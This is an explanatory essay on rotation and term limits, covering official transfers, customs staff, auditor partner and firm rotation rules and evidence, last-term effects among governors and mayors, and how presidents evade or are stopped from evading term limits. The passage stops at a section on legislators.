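One remedy is to guarantee officers a minimum time in each posting, so that a politician cannot move them early for refusing a request. A draft Indian law proposed limits on transfers in the first two years of a posting. When the government consulted the states, eleven accepted a two-year minimum for the officers who run districts, and ten refused.

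### What the newcomer does not know

Customs services, like others, lose local knowledge when officers rotate, and those short of auditors and accountants may have no suitable replacement to send. Simple planning errors make rotation more disruptive. According to Bergin, El Salvador rotated customs staff without making sure that everyone had the access they needed, and long delays followed. Rotation also breaks up useful relationships, such as the one between an officer and an honest trader who warns him about smugglers.

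The overall effect of this is hard to judge. Iyer and Mani found no systematic difference in road building or immunisation between Indian districts with high and low transfer rates, which is some evidence that frequent moves do not ruin administration. But stays were short across the service, so even districts with low transfer rates may have lost their officers too soon to benefit from their experience. If so, the comparison would not detect the loss.

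A service can also set different rotation intervals for different jobs. Italy's customs agency sets shorter postings for riskier roles, which is consistent with the formula for the best interval if handovers are about equally disruptive in each role.

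## Changing auditors

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, questions the managers' estimates, and states in a public report whether the accounts give a fair picture of the company. Investors and lenders rely on the report because they cannot inspect the books themselves. But the company pays for the audit, and although shareholders usually make the formal appointment, managers often have a large say in the choice. An auditor who rejects a flattering figure may therefore lose the client.

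According to TXCPA's *The Case for and Against Mandatory Rotation of Audit Firms* (2024), 18 companies have had the same audit firm for at least 100 years, though the people who do the work change much more often.

### A new person or a new firm

A partner in the accounting firm leads each audit and is responsible for the result. Under partner rotation, another partner from the same firm takes over after a set number of years, while most of the team, the methods and the files stay. Under firm rotation, the company must hire a different accounting firm, so the partner and the whole team change at once.

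Supporters of both rules worry that an auditor who has dealt with the same finance director for years may start to accept her explanations and repeat last year's tests, and that a dishonest director can learn which accounts the tests miss. A newcomer may ask questions that the old auditor has stopped asking, which researchers call the fresh-look effect. The outgoing auditor may also take more care over the last audit because a successor will see it, much as the Argentine loan officers did. A successor from a rival firm is a greater threat because a partner who exposes a colleague's mistake also embarrasses her own employer.

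Only firm rotation limits how much money an accounting firm can lose by disagreeing with a client. Suppose a firm earns a profit of $1 million a year from an audit and expects to keep the client for another twenty years. If it would lose the client by rejecting the accounts, it stands to lose $20 million, ignoring interest. With two years left under a ten-year limit, it would lose only $2 million. Changing only the partner leaves the $20 million at stake, though the new partner may care less about a relationship that someone else built.

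Opponents reply that familiarity also gives an auditor useful knowledge. An auditor who has visited a company's warehouses for years knows where staff always count the stock late. A new firm has to learn such things during the audit, and it has less reason to learn them thoroughly if it must leave in a few years. The company also has to run a selection process and explain its business again. Rotating the partner but keeping the firm preserves more of this knowledge.

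### The rules

The United States has required partner rotation since 1978. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, cut the limit from seven years to five but did not require firm rotation. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) reports that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, raised the idea in 2011. Most of the 684 letters it received were opposed, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid such a rule. The Board dropped the idea. According to *Audit regulation and auditors’ behaviour*, it later required auditors to state the year in which they began auditing the company, starting with financial years ending on or after 15 December 2017.

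Under rules adopted after the financial crisis, the European Union has since 2016 required listed companies, banks and insurers to rotate both their audit firms and the partners who lead the audits. The basic limit for a firm is ten years, after which it cannot return for four. Member states can set a shorter limit, or allow up to twenty years if the company puts the audit out to public tender and up to twenty-four if it appoints a second firm to share the work. The European Commission had first proposed a basic limit of six years.

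| Rules as of 2024 | Limit for a partner | Limit for a firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years | None |
| EU default | 7 years | 10 years, which states may extend to 20 or 24 |
| Netherlands | 5 years | 10 years, with no extension |
| Italy | 7 years | 9 years |

Several countries have adopted firm rotation and then abandoned it. South Korea required it from 2006 to 2010 before going back to partner rotation alone. South Africa's audit regulator announced in 2017 that it would require firm rotation from 2023. The Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside in May 2023, weeks after it took effect, because the regulator had no legal power to make it. The court did not decide whether rotation works.

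### What researchers can measure

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the chance, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, quote this definition. It amounts to

quality = chance of discovering a breach × chance of reporting it once discovered

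A captured auditor fails to report the breaches she discovers, while a newcomer who does not know the business is more likely to miss them. Suppose a long-serving auditor discovers 80% of breaches and reports 70% of those, or 56% of the total. Her successor discovers only 60% but reports 90% of those, or 54% of the total. Rotation would then make the auditor much more independent but leave audit quality almost unchanged.

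Researchers can't observe either chance, so they look for indirect evidence in companies' accounts. The most common measure uses accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for yet. If a company reports a profit of $100 million but took in $80 million in cash, its accruals are $20 million. If a statistical model predicts $12 million for a company of its size and growth, the other $8 million is abnormal accruals. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers stretched their estimates and the auditor let them, but they may also mean that the company had an unusual year.

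Another measure is the restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. A restatement shows that an earlier audit missed something, but errors that nobody finds are never restated. A new auditor who finds old errors will increase the number of restatements, so a rise after rotation can be a good sign. Researchers also examine how closely share returns follow reported profits. A closer link suggests that investors trust the figures more, though their trust may be misplaced.

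None of these measures directly shows whom the auditor was serving. An auditor may accept a doubtful figure because she wants to keep the client or because she thinks it is right. And if the managers are honest, a captured auditor will leave no trace in the accounts.

### Evidence on new partners

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) examines American partner rotation between 2008 and 2014, using confidential data from the audit regulator. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to the trade publication CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not fall as partners served longer, and there was little sign that new partners brought a fresh perspective. Audit hours rose after a rotation while fees fell, so the audit firms seem to have paid for much of the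 new partner's learning.

The effect may be small partly because firms prepare carefully for the change. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of "shadowing", in which the incoming partner follows the outgoing one before taking over. This eases the handover, but the newcomer may also pick up her predecessor's assumptions. *On the economics of audit partner tenure and rotation*, a 2018 version of the study, also found that low-quality audits led to early changes of partner. The partners who reach their fifth year may therefore be better than average, which could hide some of the harm from long service.

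*Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) summarises several other studies of partner rotation, which give conflicting results. Laurion and colleagues found that misstatements were as common after rotation as before, but that companies discovered and announced more old ones, as expected if new partners take a fresh look. Kuang and colleagues found that misstatements became more likely after rotation.

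The evidence on outgoing partners is also mixed. Lennox and colleagues found that audits in China were better in both the old partner's last year and the new partner's first. But in an experiment by Winn, partners put less effort into an audit they were about to leave, although stricter enforcement reduced the problem. A departing auditor probably works harder only if she expects someone to check her work.

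### Italy's two limits

Italy has limited audit firms to nine years with a client since 1975, and added a six-year limit for audit partners in 2006. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of the two rules. When a new partner arrived, abnormal accruals and similar signs of aggressive accounting were between 26% and 36% lower, and share returns followed reported profits more closely. Changing the firm brought no measurable further improvement, and it weakened the link between profits and share returns.

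A new firm always brings a new partner, so one explanation is that the company gained from the new person but lost as much from the old firm's departure. If so, partner rotation alone would be the better policy. Horton and colleagues offer another explanation, that partner rotation worked because firm rotation would follow. Italian partners knew that a rival firm would eventually see their files, so they had more reason to correct a colleague's mistakes. American partners don't face mandatory firm rotation, which could explain why Gipper and colleagues found so little benefit. Italy has never had partner rotation without firm rotation, so its data cannot show which explanation is right.

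The two limits can also conflict. Italy later raised the partner's limit to seven years. If the first partner serves all seven, the second has only two before the firm must leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at companies whose partner had the shorter term. They had expected such partners to put less effort into learning about the client, having little time to benefit from it. They also expected these partners to inherit too little of the previous partner's unwritten knowledge and to face weaker checks from a successor.

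This is compatible with the earlier Italian result, because a new partner may improve the average audit but do less good if she is about to leave. The problem also seems avoidable. Under the EU's default limits of seven years for a partner and ten for a firm, a second partner may have only three years, but the Dutch limits of five and ten let two partners serve equal terms.

### Evidence on new firms

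European auditors now have to list "key audit matters" in their reports, the issues they considered most significant in the audit, such as the value of a struggling subsidiary. These lists provide the clearest sign that a new firm looks at a company differently. Federsel compared the lists from one year to the next at 1,542 companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. The sample had 6,103 company-years, with 555 changes of audit firm and 1,089 changes of audit partner.

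In years when neither the audit firm nor the partner changed, about 19% of the matters on the list were new. After allowing for differences between companies, Federsel found that a new firm raised the share of new matters by 18 percentage points and a new partner raised it by 3. The effect appeared only in the year of the change.

New firms therefore flag different things, but not clearly better ones. After a change of firm, the average report gained about one matter and lost about one, compared with roughly half a matter each way in an ordinary year, so the total hardly changed. Federsel also cites British research by Rousseau and Zehms, who found that auditors' lists for new clients resemble those they write for existing ones. Some of the change may come from the auditor's habits rather than from anything she discovered at the company. Even so, a different routine makes it harder for a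 manager to hide things where he knows nobody will look.

The Dutch study by de Jong and colleagues shows more of the costs. The Netherlands had planned an eight-year limit before it adopted the EU rule, and many companies changed auditors early. Of 114 listed companies, 74 changed audit firms at least once in the financial years 2012 to 2016. The researchers compared the last and first audits around each change with ordinary years, looking for signs of strictness such as qualified opinions and late accounts. Most of these signs had no statistical link with rotation, but companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down their assets in an outgoing auditor's last year. The auditor may have relaxed, but such warnings also depend on how business is going.

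De Jong and colleagues also surveyed auditors, companies, regulators and investors. About 57% agreed that the risk of errors was higher in an audit firm's first year with a client, and 18% disagreed. The survey recorded opinions and did not count errors, although people often quote this result as evidence of more first-year errors. Two-thirds of those surveyed still wanted a maximum term.

The fees give some reason for concern about first-year audits. Among the 25 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, fees fell by an average of 9.4% in the new audit firm's first year. At other listed companies they rose by an average of 16.3%, but the median rise was 0.9%, so a few large increases account for most of the average. Audit firms apparently gave discounts to win prestigious clients. A firm that has cut its fee may also cut its hours when it has the most to learn, and it has a reason to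 keep the client long enough to recover the discount. One company used the change to reduce its audit to the legal minimum.

EU law requires the old firm to give the new one a handover file, to limit the loss of knowledge. Many survey respondents wanted better files, but one pointed out that a heavily regulated handover fits poorly with the idea of a fresh perspective. A list of the company's warehouses would save time without doing much harm, but it might be better to leave out the old auditor's view of which warehouse managers are trustworthy.

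Laboratory evidence is more favourable to rotation. In a 2001 experiment, Dopuch, King and Schwartz found that people playing auditors were less willing to issue reports biased in a manager's favour when the rules forced them to rotate. This is a more direct measure of independence than accruals are. But a short game can hardly reproduce the years it takes to understand a real company, so it is better at showing the benefits of rotation than the drawbacks.

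Experience may also soften opposition. Florio reports that people surveyed in South Africa before the rule took effect expected it to be costly. Harber and colleagues later spoke to the heads of audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit. Those whose companies had changed firms early were pleasantly surprised by the fresh perspective and found that losing the old firm's knowledge did less harm than they had feared. However, they may have been more open to the idea in the first place, because they had chosen to move early.

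### Four firms to choose from

Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, dominate the audits of large companies. In 2011 these "Big Four" had more than 85% of the market in most EU countries. European lawmakers hoped that forcing companies to change auditors would give smaller firms a chance to compete, while opponents predicted that large companies would swap one of the four for another.

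So far the opponents look mostly right. In Federsel's sample, 72% of the changes were from one Big Four firm to another. About 14% were from a Big Four firm to a smaller one and 7% went the other way, so smaller firms gained a little. De Jong and colleagues found the Dutch market as concentrated as before. Some smaller firms there had stopped auditing listed companies, and de Jong and colleagues suspect that regulation, legal liability and the scale of the work matter more than a lack of opportunities to bid. In Florio's review, every study of concentration had findings unfavourable to firm rotation, but none was based on the measured effects of a rule in force.

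A company may have even fewer than four candidates, since its present auditor has to leave and another of the four may be unsuitable because it sells the company other services. The remaining candidates then have a strong bargaining position, and the same few firms will keep taking over one another's clients. A firm that expects a rival to inspect its work next year might be reluctant to draw attention to the rival's mistakes, although finding fault with a competitor can also help a firm's business.

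### Why the studies disagree

Florio reviewed 128 studies of auditor rotation published between 2000 and 2022. She classed 43 as favourable, 41 as unfavourable, 33 as neutral and 11 as mixed. This count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, but it shows that neither side can claim a consensus.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying rotation in places that don't require it. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 covered countries that had never required it. Many of these compared companies that had kept their auditors for a long time with companies that had not. American studies of this kind generally found better audits in longer relationships. But if auditors tend to drop clients with chaotic books after a few years, the relationships that last twenty years will mostly involve well-run companies, whose accounts will look better even if long service does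 no good. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) shows that the usual comparisons suffer from this sort of bias. Researchers need to follow the same company and auditor over time to learn what long service does.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors, which let researchers, including Singer and Zhang, study changes that the clients had not chosen. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang concluded that long relationships with an audit firm still harmed audit quality after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so changing the partner was not enough. However, Andersen's clients were leaving a disgraced firm, so their new auditors had unusually good reasons to be suspicious.

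Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, reached the opposite conclusion using an economic model of how companies and audit firms choose each other. In their estimates, longer relationships make audits cheaper and better, and forced rotation loses some of those benefits. A model can be used to test a rule that a country has never tried, but the results depend on how well it predicts companies' and auditors' reactions.

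According to Florio, studies from countries that have required firm rotation tend to be more favourable to it. Her main example is Italy. But studies from South Korea and Indonesia found that audit quality was lower under firm rotation and improved after the rule ended. Enforcement, the supply of competent auditors and the risk of lawsuits differ between countries, so a rule that works in Italy might not work in South Korea.

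*Mandatory Audit Rotation*, an international study, found that audit markets seemed to improve on average after countries adopted rotation rules, but that quality was lower in the years just before and after each change of auditor. A researcher who looked only at those years would see the lower quality and miss any longer-term benefit.

The most recent overview, *Auditor rotation* (Cameran and Pettinicchio, 2026), concludes that requiring companies to change audit firms has limited or negative effects on audit quality, and that rotating partners may be the more balanced choice. This seems reasonable for overall quality, since partner rotation costs less and there is little evidence that changing firms brings any extra benefit. The main doubt is whether partner rotation would work as well without the threat of a rival firm.

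The case for firm rotation is somewhat better if the aim is to prevent capture. Florio found that the 12 studies of auditor independence were favourable to rotation overall, unlike the much larger group on audit quality. Rotation would produce this pattern if it made auditors more willing to report problems but less able to find them. However, five of the 12 studies come from Spain, which abandoned firm rotation in the 1990s before it had much chance to work.

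## Term limits for presidents, governors and mayors

A mayor who reaches a term limit must leave the post, unlike an audit partner, who rotates off one client and moves on to another. The limit therefore curbs the mayor's power but also prevents voters from rewarding good conduct in his last term with re-election. A president may also be powerful enough to abolish the limit before it applies to him.

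### Three differences between a first term and a last one

Comparing officials who can run again with those who cannot is the obvious way to measure the last-term effect, but it can hide any harm from taking away the reward of re-election. Officials in a last term have usually had more practice, and most have survived an election in which voters could have removed them. Both differences should make last-term officials look better.

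Evidence from American governors helps separate these effects, because states have different limits and have changed them over time. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, studied governors between 1950 and 1986. When a limit prevented a Democratic governor from running again, state taxes and spending rose, and state income fell. Governors therefore seem to change policy once they no longer face the voters. This is weaker evidence that they behave worse, since a governor who raises taxes in his last term may believe that the schools need the money. *Constitutional End Games*, by the constitutional lawyers Dixon and Landau (2020), reports that some political scientists predict limits will reduce government spending. The rise in spending under Democratic governors counts against that prediction.

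The effect seemed to disappear in later data. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) explained why in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, using two comparisons. They compared governors in the same term who differed in whether they could run again, to isolate the incentive of re-election. They also compared governors in different terms who had the same right to run, to isolate the combined effect of experience and selection. Economic growth was higher under governors who could run again, while taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower. Re-elected governors had the same advantages over first-term governors.

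The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a first-term governor who cannot run again scores 50 for performance, and that the prospect of re-election and having already won re-election each add 4 points. A first-term governor who can run again and a second-term governor who cannot will then both score 54, so a researcher who compares only these two will find no last-term effect.

Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. In the 1950s, many states with term limits barred governors from serving consecutive terms, so governors who could not run again were often in their first term. Most of these states later allowed two consecutive terms, so their last-term governors had already won re-election.

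The study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of selection, because second-term officeholders have both served a term and won re-election. A term limit may also change who runs. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that it discourages people who want to rule for life and attracts those with more moderate ambitions. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the people who decided not to run.

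These results favour two terms over one. Under a single-term limit, officials are always in their last permitted term, and voters can't dismiss a bad incumbent or keep a good one. Under a two-term limit, if a fraction w of officials win a second term, the last permitted term makes up w/(1 + w) of all time in office, or a third if half of them win.

### Theft in Brazil and favoured builders in Italy

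Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms. In 2003 the federal government began to choose municipalities by public lottery and send auditors to check how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports from nearly 500 municipalities and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than those who could not.

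Because the towns were chosen by lottery, the sample was not skewed toward those with bad reputations. But the lottery did not decide which towns had a second-term mayor, so Ferraz and Finan also made narrower comparisons. They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election and were presumably just as good at politics, and with first-term mayors who had held office before. The difference remained in both comparisons. It was larger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption, so the prospect of re-election seems to matter most where little else restrains a mayor.

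If the 27% figure is correct and half of all mayors win a second term, average theft would be about 18% lower under a two-term limit than under a one-term limit. This assumes that staying in office longer does not itself make mayors more corrupt.

Evidence from Italy suggests that term limits might curb collusion between mayors and contractors. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017) compared public works contracts in towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won another term with those in towns where he narrowly lost. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the towns should otherwise be similar. Where the mayor stayed, fewer firms bid for contracts and the town paid more. Contracts were also more likely to go to local firms, and to go to the same firm repeatedly. Coviello and Gagliarducci think mayors gradually come to collude with a few favoured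 bidders.

A mayor who narrowly wins a second term may also be unable to run for a third, so the last-term effect could explain part of this result. When Italy introduced a two-term limit in 1993, mayors already in office could serve one more term than those who came later. The researchers used this difference as a second comparison, which helps address the problem, and again found that longer service was associated with worse procurement.

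Both the Brazilian and the Italian study found worse conduct among mayors who had been in office longer, but they disagree mainly about the cause. Ferraz and Finan attribute the problem in Brazil to the lack of a future election, so their result favours letting mayors run again. Coviello and Gagliarducci attribute it in Italy to relationships that developed over the years, which favours making mayors leave.

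Both explanations could be right, because the studies measured different kinds of wrongdoing. A mayor can divert a federal grant without a long-standing partner, and has less to lose by doing so once he cannot run again. Favouring a builder depends on a relationship that takes time to develop and that, as in the bribery game, both sides expect to continue. A term limit could therefore reduce collusion with contractors while increasing theft in a mayor's last term. A town that adopts a limit would do well to schedule an audit for the end of that term.

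### Five ways round a presidential limit

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg and colleagues (2020) examined how often presidents evade their term limits. For every country whose constitution included a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, they listed each time a president's permitted time in office ran out, up to August 2018. They found 234 cases in 106 countries, counting a president twice if he extended his time in office and then reached the new limit.

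The researchers used news reports and scholarly work to establish whether each country's president tried to stay in office, how, and with what result. They counted any formal step, such as a court case or a proposed amendment, as an attempt. They also counted an informal proposal if the president took concrete steps and it caused unrest. They included Zambia's Frederick Chiluba because he bullied opponents over an amendment, though he dropped it the day before it was due in parliament. They excluded Argentina's Cristina Fernández de Kirchner because she never took up her supporters' suggestion of a third term.

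The survey found 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded. In 46 of the 60, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution.

| Main route | What the president does | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the limit in the existing constitution | 40 | 25 |
| New constitution | Claims that terms under the old one no longer count | 5 | 5 |
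| Courts | Gets judges to reinterpret or remove the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Controlled successor | Installs someone he expects to direct | 6 | 2 |
| Delayed election | Stays on because the country is supposedly too unstable to vote | 3 | 3 |

The figures for the rarer routes are less reliable. Elsewhere, Versteeg and colleagues give a success rate of about two-thirds for delayed elections and mention only five attempts to install a controlled successor. The successes with new constitutions also include the attempt by Senegal's Abdoulaye Wade, who persuaded a court to let him run again in 2012 but lost the election.

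Presidents who want to stay past their term limits often try to amend the constitution because that would make staying legal. Sixteen presidents tried to abolish their limits, and all of them succeeded. Fifteen asked for just one more term, and eleven of them failed. Asking for more is probably not a better tactic in itself. Presidents with enough power to abolish a limit do so, while weaker ones ask for one more term and often fail to get it.

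Some amendments mainly benefit one incumbent. Rwanda's 2015 amendment allowed Paul Kagame one more seven-year term and then two five-year terms, so he could stay until 2034, while his successors may serve only ten years. Uganda abolished its term limit in 2005, but the constitution still barred anyone over 75 from running for president. Yoweri Museveni would have been too old for the 2021 election, so parliament removed the age limit in 2017.

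Writing a new constitution is risky for a president, who may find it hard to control the assembly that drafts it. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, and the result included the country's first presidential term limit. But if a new constitution is coming anyway, the president can argue that it resets the count of terms served. Sudan's 2005 constitution set a limit of two five-year terms, and the sixteen years that Omar al-Bashir had already ruled did not count toward it.

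Judges can remove a term limit without a public vote. In Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia, they ruled that term limits violated the right to participate equally in politics. Bolivia's court also held that the constitution's drafters had not really wanted a limit, although they had put one in four articles. Burundi's constitution limited presidents to two terms and said that the people elect them directly. The court decided that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count because parliament had chosen him for it. By then, the court's vice-president had fled the country, citing death threats.

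Delaying an election usually gives a president only an extra year or two in office, because presidents run out of excuses for the delay. Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos was an exception. His term should have ended in 2002, when the civil war ended, but the country held no presidential election until 2012.

Installing a controlled successor, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev, was the least successful way to evade term limits. Once in office, the successor has the powers of the presidency and may stop taking orders.

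### Who stops a president from staying

Fifteen of the 40 attempts at amendment failed (38%, which Versteeg and colleagues round to 40%). Public resistance defeated twelve of them. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building. In Malawi, Bakili Muluzi used bribes and a party militia to try to pass an amendment abolishing the limit, but it fell three votes short in 2002. He then asked for just one extra term, and that attempt did worse, as business leaders joined the churches and foreign donors already opposing him.

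Presidents often misjudge their chances, partly because people living under a repressive government often hide their opinions. A president may not realise how many people oppose him until a protest begins. An amendment also gives opponents who agree on little else a reason to act together. A court case attracts less attention, and the president only has to win over a few judges.

In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party stopped him from staying past the term limit. Senior politicians who want their turn as president have good reason to defend a limit. Limits can help undemocratic governments for the same reason. Mexico's presidents left office on schedule, which helped their party hold power for more than seventy years because ambitious members could wait for a vacancy instead of plotting a coup.

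Only one court permanently stopped a president's attempt to overstay. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, and he stepped down. Niger's court tried to block Mamadou Tandja's referendum in 2009, but he replaced the judges and held it anyway. Soldiers overthrew him the following year. Judges were far more likely to help presidents overstay than to stop them, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts.

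### How often limits hold

Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. But 60 attempts in 234 cases is only 26%, and Dixon and Landau, citing the same study, say roughly a quarter. The researchers may have calculated the one-third figure from a smaller total that excluded presidents who left office before their limits applied. About 17% of the 234 cases were successful evasions.

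Ginsburg and colleagues sounded more optimistic in their earlier study of constitutions since 1789, concluding that limits are "surprisingly effective", at least in democracies. They found no evidence that limits are associated with the collapse of democracy, although limits may sometimes cause a country to replace its constitution early. Their data include nine cases in which a leader ignored the constitution outright, such as Peru in 1933, whereas Versteeg and colleagues found none after 2000.

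The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ginsburg and colleagues emphasise established democracies, where most leaders leave on time, while the later survey covers many weaker democracies. It is also the first global survey to include failed attempts to get around term limits, which are cases where the limit held.

Neither study shows how many presidents left because of the limit. Some would have retired anyway. Although no law required it, American presidents followed George Washington's example of serving no more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt broke with it in 1940. Others may have wanted to stay but concluded that they would fail. A survey of attempts leaves out these cases, even though they are the limit's clearest successes.

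### Making limits stick

Many countries protect their term limits by making them harder to amend than the rest of the constitution. Tunisia's 2014 constitution prohibited any change to its limit. Honduras went further and barred from public office anyone who advocated changing the limit. Its army expelled President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 because of a planned referendum, but less than six years later its supreme court removed the limit. Dixon and Landau argue that such barriers can backfire by pushing presidents to challenge the limits in court.

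They recommend a weaker limit, which would make a president leave after one or two terms but let him run again later. A president who can hope to return has more reason to obey the limit than one who is banned for life. While he is away, he loses the advantages of incumbency, other politicians in his party build their own reputations, and voters may find they can manage without him.

A simple calculation shows when a temporary ban might persuade a president to leave office. Suppose he values another term at 1 and a failed attempt to stay at −1, and has a two-in-three chance of success, the average in the survey. Trying to stay is then worth 2/3 − 1/3, or 1/3. Leaving is worth nothing to him under a lifetime ban, so he tries to stay. Under a temporary ban, leaving is worth his chance of winning the office back, so he leaves if he thinks that chance is better than one in three.

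But if he expects to stay for four more terms, a successful attempt is worth 4 and trying is worth 7/3, which is more than the hope of one later term is worth. The proposal is therefore more likely to persuade a president of moderate strength than one who could abolish limits entirely.

A temporary ban also gives a president more reason to install a successor he controls, since he can later take the office back. Putin formally complied with Russia's ban on a third consecutive term in 2008, ran much of the government as prime minister and returned as president in 2012. Dixon and Landau would therefore combine the temporary ban with rules against governing through relatives or close associates, and with incentives for former presidents to take up non-partisan work.

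### Limits removed since the survey

China had abolished its presidential term limit in March 2018, but the survey left out Xi Jinping because his second term had not yet ended. He began a third term in 2023. Russia amended its constitution in 2020 so that Putin's earlier terms no longer counted, which lets him stay until 2036 if he keeps winning elections.

El Salvador got around its presidential term limit first through a court ruling and then through a constitutional amendment. Its constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms. In May 2021 a legislature controlled by Nayib Bukele's party replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and that September the new judges ruled that he could run again. He won a second term in 2024. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six, and bring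 the next election forward to 2027. It had already changed the rule that required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment.

El Salvador is a difficult case for Dixon and Landau, because it had the kind of limit they recommend. Bukele could have left office and run again later. But he was popular, his party controlled the legislature, and friendly judges had made it easy for him to stay.

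Several African countries have also removed their limits. The Central African Republic did so in a new constitution in 2023, and President Faustin-Archange Touadéra won a third term in December 2025. Chad's parliament voted in October 2025 for seven-year terms that a president can renew without limit. A limit on one office does little good if its power can move to another, as happened in Togo. A new constitution there in 2024 moved most executive power from the president to a head of government whom parliament chooses and who faces no term limit. The sitting president, Faure Gnassingbé, took that job in May 2025.

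Courts have also done more to protect limits than the survey suggests. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that there is no human right to unlimited re-election, contradicting the argument that succeeded in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia. Bolivia's constitutional court reversed its own position in 2023, and Evo Morales could not run in 2025. In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council overturned a ten-month delay to the presidential election, and President Macky Sall left office that April. But Morales had been out of power for four years when the Bolivian court ruled, so its decision is weak evidence that courts can stop a sitting president.

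### A third term in the United States

Congress proposed the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, after Roosevelt won four presidential elections, and the states ratified it in 1951. Changing it would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states. In January 2025 Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, proposed allowing a third term for presidents whose first two were not consecutive. This would allow Donald Trump to run again but not Barack Obama. The proposal has very little chance, since either major party can block an amendment.

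Trump has made conflicting statements about seeking a third term. As early as 2018 he joked about staying on, which Versteeg and colleagues did not count as an attempt to do so. In March 2025 he told NBC News that he was not joking about a third term, but that October he acknowledged that he was not allowed to run.

Debate about ways round the limit focuses on the word "elected". The Twenty-Second Amendment says that nobody "shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice", which does not explicitly stop a former president from reaching the office in some other way. Versteeg and colleagues describe a suggestion by the Yale law professor Akhil Amar that two politicians could alternate as president and vice-president. If they resigned and took over from each other at the right times, one of them might hold power for up to sixteen years.

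Under a simpler version, a twice-elected president would run for vice-president and take over when the new president resigned. But the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone constitutionally ineligible to be president from becoming vice-president. Supporters reply that a person barred from being elected president again may still be eligible to hold the office. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Trump said in October 2025 that he would not try this route because voters would dislike it.

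Dixon and Landau think the American presidential term limit is more vulnerable than people assume, because a president who can't amend the constitution has more reason to seek influence over the courts. Clear wording alone is unlikely to protect the limit, since the Nicaraguan and Bolivian limits were also clear. It depends more on whether judges, state election officials and the president's own party would refuse to go along with an attempt to evade it.

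### Should voters be free to keep a president?

Critics of term limits argue that they are undemocratic. If voters dislike a president, they can vote him out, so a limit matters only when they might want to keep him. Uribe's approval rating reached 90% by some accounts, yet Colombia's court would not let voters decide whether he could run again.

The usual reply is that voters or their representatives chose the limit and can change it later. Ginsburg and colleagues compare a term limit to a default rule, which applies unless enough people support setting it aside. Requiring a large majority for an amendment tests whether a president's support is broad and not just a brief surge. Colombia's judges said that a constituent assembly could still make the change, but Uribe did not try to call one.

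This reply is weaker where the president controls the test. In Rwanda, 98% of voters approved Kagame's amendment, but that result is hard to interpret in a country with so little organised opposition. Abolishing a limit can also override the voters. Bolivians narrowly rejected another term for Morales in a 2016 referendum, but the court removed the limit the following year.

Limits can also preserve a real choice for voters in later elections. A president who stays for twenty years can fill the courts and the election authority with loyal appointees, and voters who tire of him may no longer be able to remove him. If a president's rivals know that he must leave, they have less reason to attempt a coup and more reason to prepare for the next election.

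Part of the disagreement disappears if any change applies only to future presidents. Bolivia's 1880 constitution had such a rule, and South Korea has one today. Many South Koreans think a single five-year term is too short, and they can debate a longer period in office without the sitting president gaining from it. Voters remain free to change the limit, but they have to judge it without knowing who will benefit. But a president with enough support to rewrite the constitution could remove this rule too.

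## Term limits for legislators

A term-limited president's successor gets all the powers of the office on the first day, but a new legislator gets one vote among many and a share of work that takes years to learn, such as questioning a budget. If many members are new at once, influence over that work can pass to people who face no limit. Most of the evidence comes from American state legislatures, because some states have limits and others don't.

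### Where the knowledge goes

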